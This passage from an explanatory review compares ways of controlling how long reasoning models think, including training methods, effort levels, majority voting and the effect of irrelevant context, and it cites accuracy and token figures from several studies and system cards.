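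The method also trains against harmful overthinking. If a trace reached the right answer and then abandoned it, the edited version scores 1 and the original scores −1, with the penalty applied to the passage where the model abandoned the answer. The edited version keeps any earlier check that corrected a mistake.

Across mathematics, science and programming tests, three Qwen3 models trained this way used 22 to 28% fewer thinking tokens. Their average accuracy changed by +0.4, +0.2 and −1.0 points. The drop was in the largest model, which lost accuracy with every kind of further training the researchers tried. Because accuracy hardly rose, the models can't have recovered many lost answers, and most of the text removed was probably verbose overthinking. On programming tests, they used only 8 to 17% fewer thinking tokens, perhaps because all the training problems were mathematical.

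Wei and colleagues also tested a plain length penalty, which saved 2 to 6% of tokens and lost 1.0 to 1.6 points. But two of the three models wrote more with the penalty than after the same training without it. The penalty must have been weak, so we can't infer much about stronger ones from this comparison.

### Training on the model's own short traces

SAGE, the search method described in the last section, finds short traces that the model itself rates as probable. SAGE-RL uses these traces for training. For each question, two of the eight responses come from the search and the rest from ordinary sampling, and the reward still depends on the final answer. Since the searched traces are short and often right, the model learns to write more like them. Training a small model this way took 30.2 hours, compared with 27.1 for the ordinary method.

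The Decoder gives the overall result as scores 2.1% higher with 44.1% fewer tokens. That average combines quite different outcomes. For a 7-billion-parameter R1 model, accuracy rose by an average of 1.9 points across the four main tests and length fell by 45%. For Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, accuracy rose by 0.6 and 0.3 points on two tests and fell by 0.7 and 1.2 on the other two, while length fell by 44 to 49%. (The Decoder's article has Qwen3-8B halving its length on the 2025 AIME without losing accuracy. In the paper's table, accuracy in that run fell from 67.3% to 66.0%.)

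Some of the improvement also does not come from the search. Ordinary training on the same questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.9 points and shortened its responses by 23%, about half the changes seen with SAGE-RL. One likely reason is that training allowed only about 8,000 tokens per response. Qwen3-8B normally wrote 18,342 tokens on the 2025 AIME, and a trace that reaches the limit before giving an answer presumably receives no reward.

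### Adjusting to difficulty

A model trained to be brief may be brief on hard questions too. *DyCon* tries to adapt the amount of checking to the question's difficulty. It acts during the trace and doesn't change the model's weights, but it relies on an estimate of difficulty that the researchers fit beforehand, so it belongs partly in this section and partly in the previous one.

One method uses traces on 600 mathematics problems to fit a linear formula, w·e + b, where e is the model's activations at the end of each step. The formula predicts ln(1 + r), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where r is the number of tokens still to come. When the model works on a new question, the software lowers the scores of words such as "wait", and lowers them more when the prediction is low, which suggests that little work remains.

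With a 7-billion-parameter R1 model, this saved 16 to 39% of tokens on six sets of mathematics problems without lowering accuracy on any of them. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points on the 2024 AIME and 2.5 points on another competition, which is one extra problem on each. A cruder method, which suppresses such words all the time, saved more tokens on most tests but lowered accuracy by 10 points on both the 2024 and the 2025 AIME. That is only three problems on each exam, but it fits the idea that some doubts are useful.

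Remaining length is an odd measure of difficulty, though. If a model habitually re-checks an easy answer for another 2,000 tokens, the formula counts those tokens as remaining work and doesn't cut them. The method can therefore cut re-checking only where the model usually stops soon anyway.

### Effort levels

Early in 2025, a research model called s1 used a blunt control to lengthen its reasoning. When the model was about to end its trace, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue, and this sometimes improved the answer. Commercial models now usually offer a choice of effort levels instead.

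Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026) explains how effort levels work in its programming tool. The software sends the level with the request, and the model has learned in training how to behave at each one. At a higher level, the model thinks for longer, reads more files, runs more tests and does more before it asks the user for help. The level doesn't cap the number of tokens. Anthropic recommends the default level for most tasks and writes that it watches for overthinking during training because overthinking "degrades effectiveness".

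The guide suggests raising the effort if the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and choosing a larger model if it had all the information, clearly tried and still failed. This is sensible because more effort can get the model to do work it skipped, but it can't make up for a lack of ability.

The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June 2026, reports results on FrontierCode, which tests models on realistic programming tasks. On the hardest subset, Fable 5 solved 30.2% at the second-highest effort level, and Anthropic reports that even at medium effort it beat every other model at any level. The scores for the other levels appear only in a chart. Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, reads the chart as showing about 11.5% for Fable 5 at low effort and 30.9% at the maximum, and 5 to 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at every level. If these readings are right, extra effort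 almost tripled Fable 5's score but barely changed GPT-5.5's, and the last step up gained Fable 5 less than a percentage point.

This curve isn't clean evidence that longer reasoning helps, because a programming model at high effort may also run more tests. A failed test gives the model new evidence, unlike repeated rereading.

Other results in the card level off or decline as effort increases. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Mythos 5 scored 98.3% at low effort and 99.8% at each of the next three levels, while its average use rose from about 42,000 to 100,000 tokens per attempt. In Vending-Bench, a simulation in which the model runs a vending machine business for a year, Fable 5 earned the most at high effort, although two higher levels were available. That could be chance, but in 2025 Aryo Gema and colleagues deliberately built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned,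 including simple counting questions with distracting details.

### How averages rise while some answers get worse

More effort can raise an average score and still turn some right answers into wrong ones. Suppose extra thinking repairs 30% of wrong answers and loses 5% of right ones, which is close to the rates for the small model whose losses and repairs were compared earlier. On two tests of 100 questions, the result would be:

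| | Right before | Repaired | Lost | Right after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard test | 40 | 18 | 2 | 56 |
| Easy test | 95 | 1.5 | 4.75 | 91.75 |

The same two rates produce a gain of 16 points on the hard test and a loss of about 3 on the easy one. The loss rate is probably lower on easy questions, as the Olympiad results suggest. But a benchmark of very hard tasks will always overstate the benefit of extra effort on everyday questions, because the model starts with so few right answers to lose.

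Comparing a single answer from each of two effort levels can also make thinking look harmful when it isn't. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly at both levels, it will be right at low effort and wrong at high effort 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3). The reverse will happen equally often. A researcher has to run each question many times at each level to find the ones on which extra thinking hurts.

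### Several traces and a vote

Instead of one trace of 10,000 tokens, software can run five of 2,000 and return the most common answer. If each trace is right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that most of n traces are right (for odd n) is

> Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces out of n.

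Suppose that in the plank problem each trace reaches 3 but has a 20% chance of switching to 4 at the end for no good reason. A majority of five traces is right 94% of the time, so voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 6%. Now suppose the model has a bias toward 4 and ends on it in 60% of traces. A single trace is then right 40% of the time, but a majority of five is right only 32% of the time, and a majority of 25 only about 15%. Voting makes the model's most common answer more likely to win, whether or not that answer is correct.

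An average score doesn't show which case applies. A model that scores 80% might have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, in which case a majority vote over five answers would raise its score to 94%. Or it might always get 80% of the questions right and always get the rest wrong, in which case voting would gain nothing.

Real models are somewhere between these extremes. When Zhou and colleagues sampled repeated traces, at least a quarter of the lost answers were on problems where most traces lost the correct answer. A vote would fail on those problems unless the wrong answers happened to differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the salt-flat question wrong in 63% of attempts, and at that rate a majority of five attempts would be wrong about 73% of the time.

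The traces also have to differ enough from one another. Huang and colleagues ran a standard search that returns four responses and counted a question as solved if any of them was right. A small R1 model solved 82 of 100 problems this way, versus 81 with one ordinary random response, and Qwen3-8B solved 84 versus 82. The gains were small, probably because this kind of search tends to return near-copies of one solution.

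Length can help in choosing between traces. Huang and colleagues cite 2025 results showing that QwQ-32B's shortest responses to competition problems were 2 points more accurate than randomly chosen ones and 31% shorter. They also cite a 2025 result on that year's AIME. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to a problem, the longer response was more likely to be wrong in 72% of cases. Among traces for the same question, a long one is often a sign that something went wrong, so it may make sense to give it less weight.

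Some problems need a long trace, so splitting the budget can lower accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter model mentioned at the start scored 14 points lower on science questions with 2,000 tokens than with 10,000. A vote over five short traces would have to make up those 14 points just to match one long trace. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, which rules out most proofs and essays.

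A newer way to use parallel traces is to have them cooperate instead of vote. On a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Anthropic reports scores of 88.0% for a single copy of Mythos 5 and 93.3% for a group of copies that divide up the work and exchange messages. The groups used more tokens but often finished sooner. Cooperation probably helps most when a task splits easily into parts.

### Context that shortens the trace

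The amount of thinking also depends on things that nobody intended as a control. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave models the same problem alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, as the second question in a conversation, and together with an unrelated problem. The table compares the first two settings on 400 olympiad problems and on the GPQA science questions.

| Model and test | Accuracy alone | After Shakespeare | Tokens alone | After Shakespeare |
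| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, olympiad | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, olympiad | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 78.3% | 57.6% | 10,762 | 3,711 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 89.6% | 89.6% | 12,927 | 10,922 |

The largest reduction in trace length was 74%, for Gemini on GPQA when the question came second in a conversation, and accuracy fell by less than a point. So a model can lose most of its trace with little loss of accuracy on questions that are easy for it. In a closer test with 30 olympiad problems, most of the drop in accuracy was on the medium and hard ones.

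The models mainly cut their checking. On easier mathematics problems, the irrelevant text shortened Qwen3-32B's work up to the first candidate answer by 12%, and everything after it by 36%. To confirm that the irrelevant text was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model continue from there. It ended the trace within 64 tokens 21% of the time with the question alone, and 46% of the time after 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model also reported more confidence in the same reasoning with the irrelevant text present, which agrees with the earlier finding that higher confidence makes a model less likely to write "wait".

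Asking for maximum effort did not solve the problem. GPT-OSS-120B wrote about 14% more in both settings, so its traces after the Shakespeare text were still 51% shorter, and its accuracy there fell slightly. The other two models tested gained about 3 to 4 points. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to finished traces, much as s1 did, raised accuracy by 1.3 points for Gemma 4 and 0.7 for Qwen3.5. Also removing the irrelevant text before the model continued increased these gains to 4.8 and 1.5 points.

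Shorter traces explain only part of the drop in accuracy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on examples with irrelevant text went back to writing traces of nearly normal length. It still scored only 93.8% after 32,000 tokens of such text, compared with 96.1% without it. The extra context seems to make checks less effective as well as less common. These tests are artificial, but an AI agent that has been working for hours also has a lot of irrelevant text in its input. An effort level that works well on isolated questions may therefore lead to too little checking in the middle of a long task.

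### What each control can fix

| Control | What it can reduce | What it leaves or may worsen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length penalty | Long traces of every kind | May teach quick guesses on hard questions |
| Dynamic Rollout Editing | Text after the correct answer, including text that loses it | Needs a reliable answer key during training |
| SAGE-RL | Long detours, when the model also has a short solution | Wrong answers that the model finds probable |
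| *DyCon* | Re-checking when little work seems to remain | Re-checking that the model always does |
| Higher effort | Skipped steps and missing tests | Lack of ability; some right answers lost |
| Voting | Errors that differ from trace to trace | Errors that most traces share |

All of these methods would probably fail on Claude Opus 4.6's triangle problem. If the model had memorised 48, most of its traces could end there, and a vote would select it. More effort would give the model more room to switch between answers, and less would give it fewer chances to reject 48. Dynamic Rollout Editing would be the worst, because the answer key wrongly listed 48, so the method would cut the trace soon after 48 appeared and train the model to stop there.
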